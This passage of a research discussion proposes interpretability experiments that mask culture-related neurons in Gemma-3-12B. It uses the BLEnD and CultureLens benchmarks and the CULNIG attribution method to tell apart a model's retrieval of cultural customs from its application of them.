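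The masking results are ambiguous for the same reason. When masking lowers Gemma-3-12B's BLEnD score, the model may have lost access to the facts, or the country's name may no longer influence the answer enough. The smaller losses on short-answer questions don't show which of these happened.

CultureLens could help separate knowing a custom from acting on it. An experimenter could mask Gemma's culture-general neurons and ask about the birthday present twice, once naming only the country and once also stating the true norm. If masking reduced agreement with the norm only when the prompt didn't state it, the masked model could still apply a stated custom, and the neurons would more likely be needed to retrieve the custom. If agreement fell in both cases, the neurons would be needed for something broader, such as applying customs or writing advice at all. Adding a single Indonesian word to the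 prompt would then test whether a stronger cue could bring the custom back.

Researchers could also look directly for the neurons that override knowledge by computing attribution scores on CultureLens choices that include a false norm. The natural candidates are neurons with strongly negative scores. CULNIG takes each neuron's maximum score over tokens, which would tend to miss them, so the search should use the minimum instead. If these neurons carry the false norm, masking them should restore the right answer mainly on items the model gets right when given only the country.
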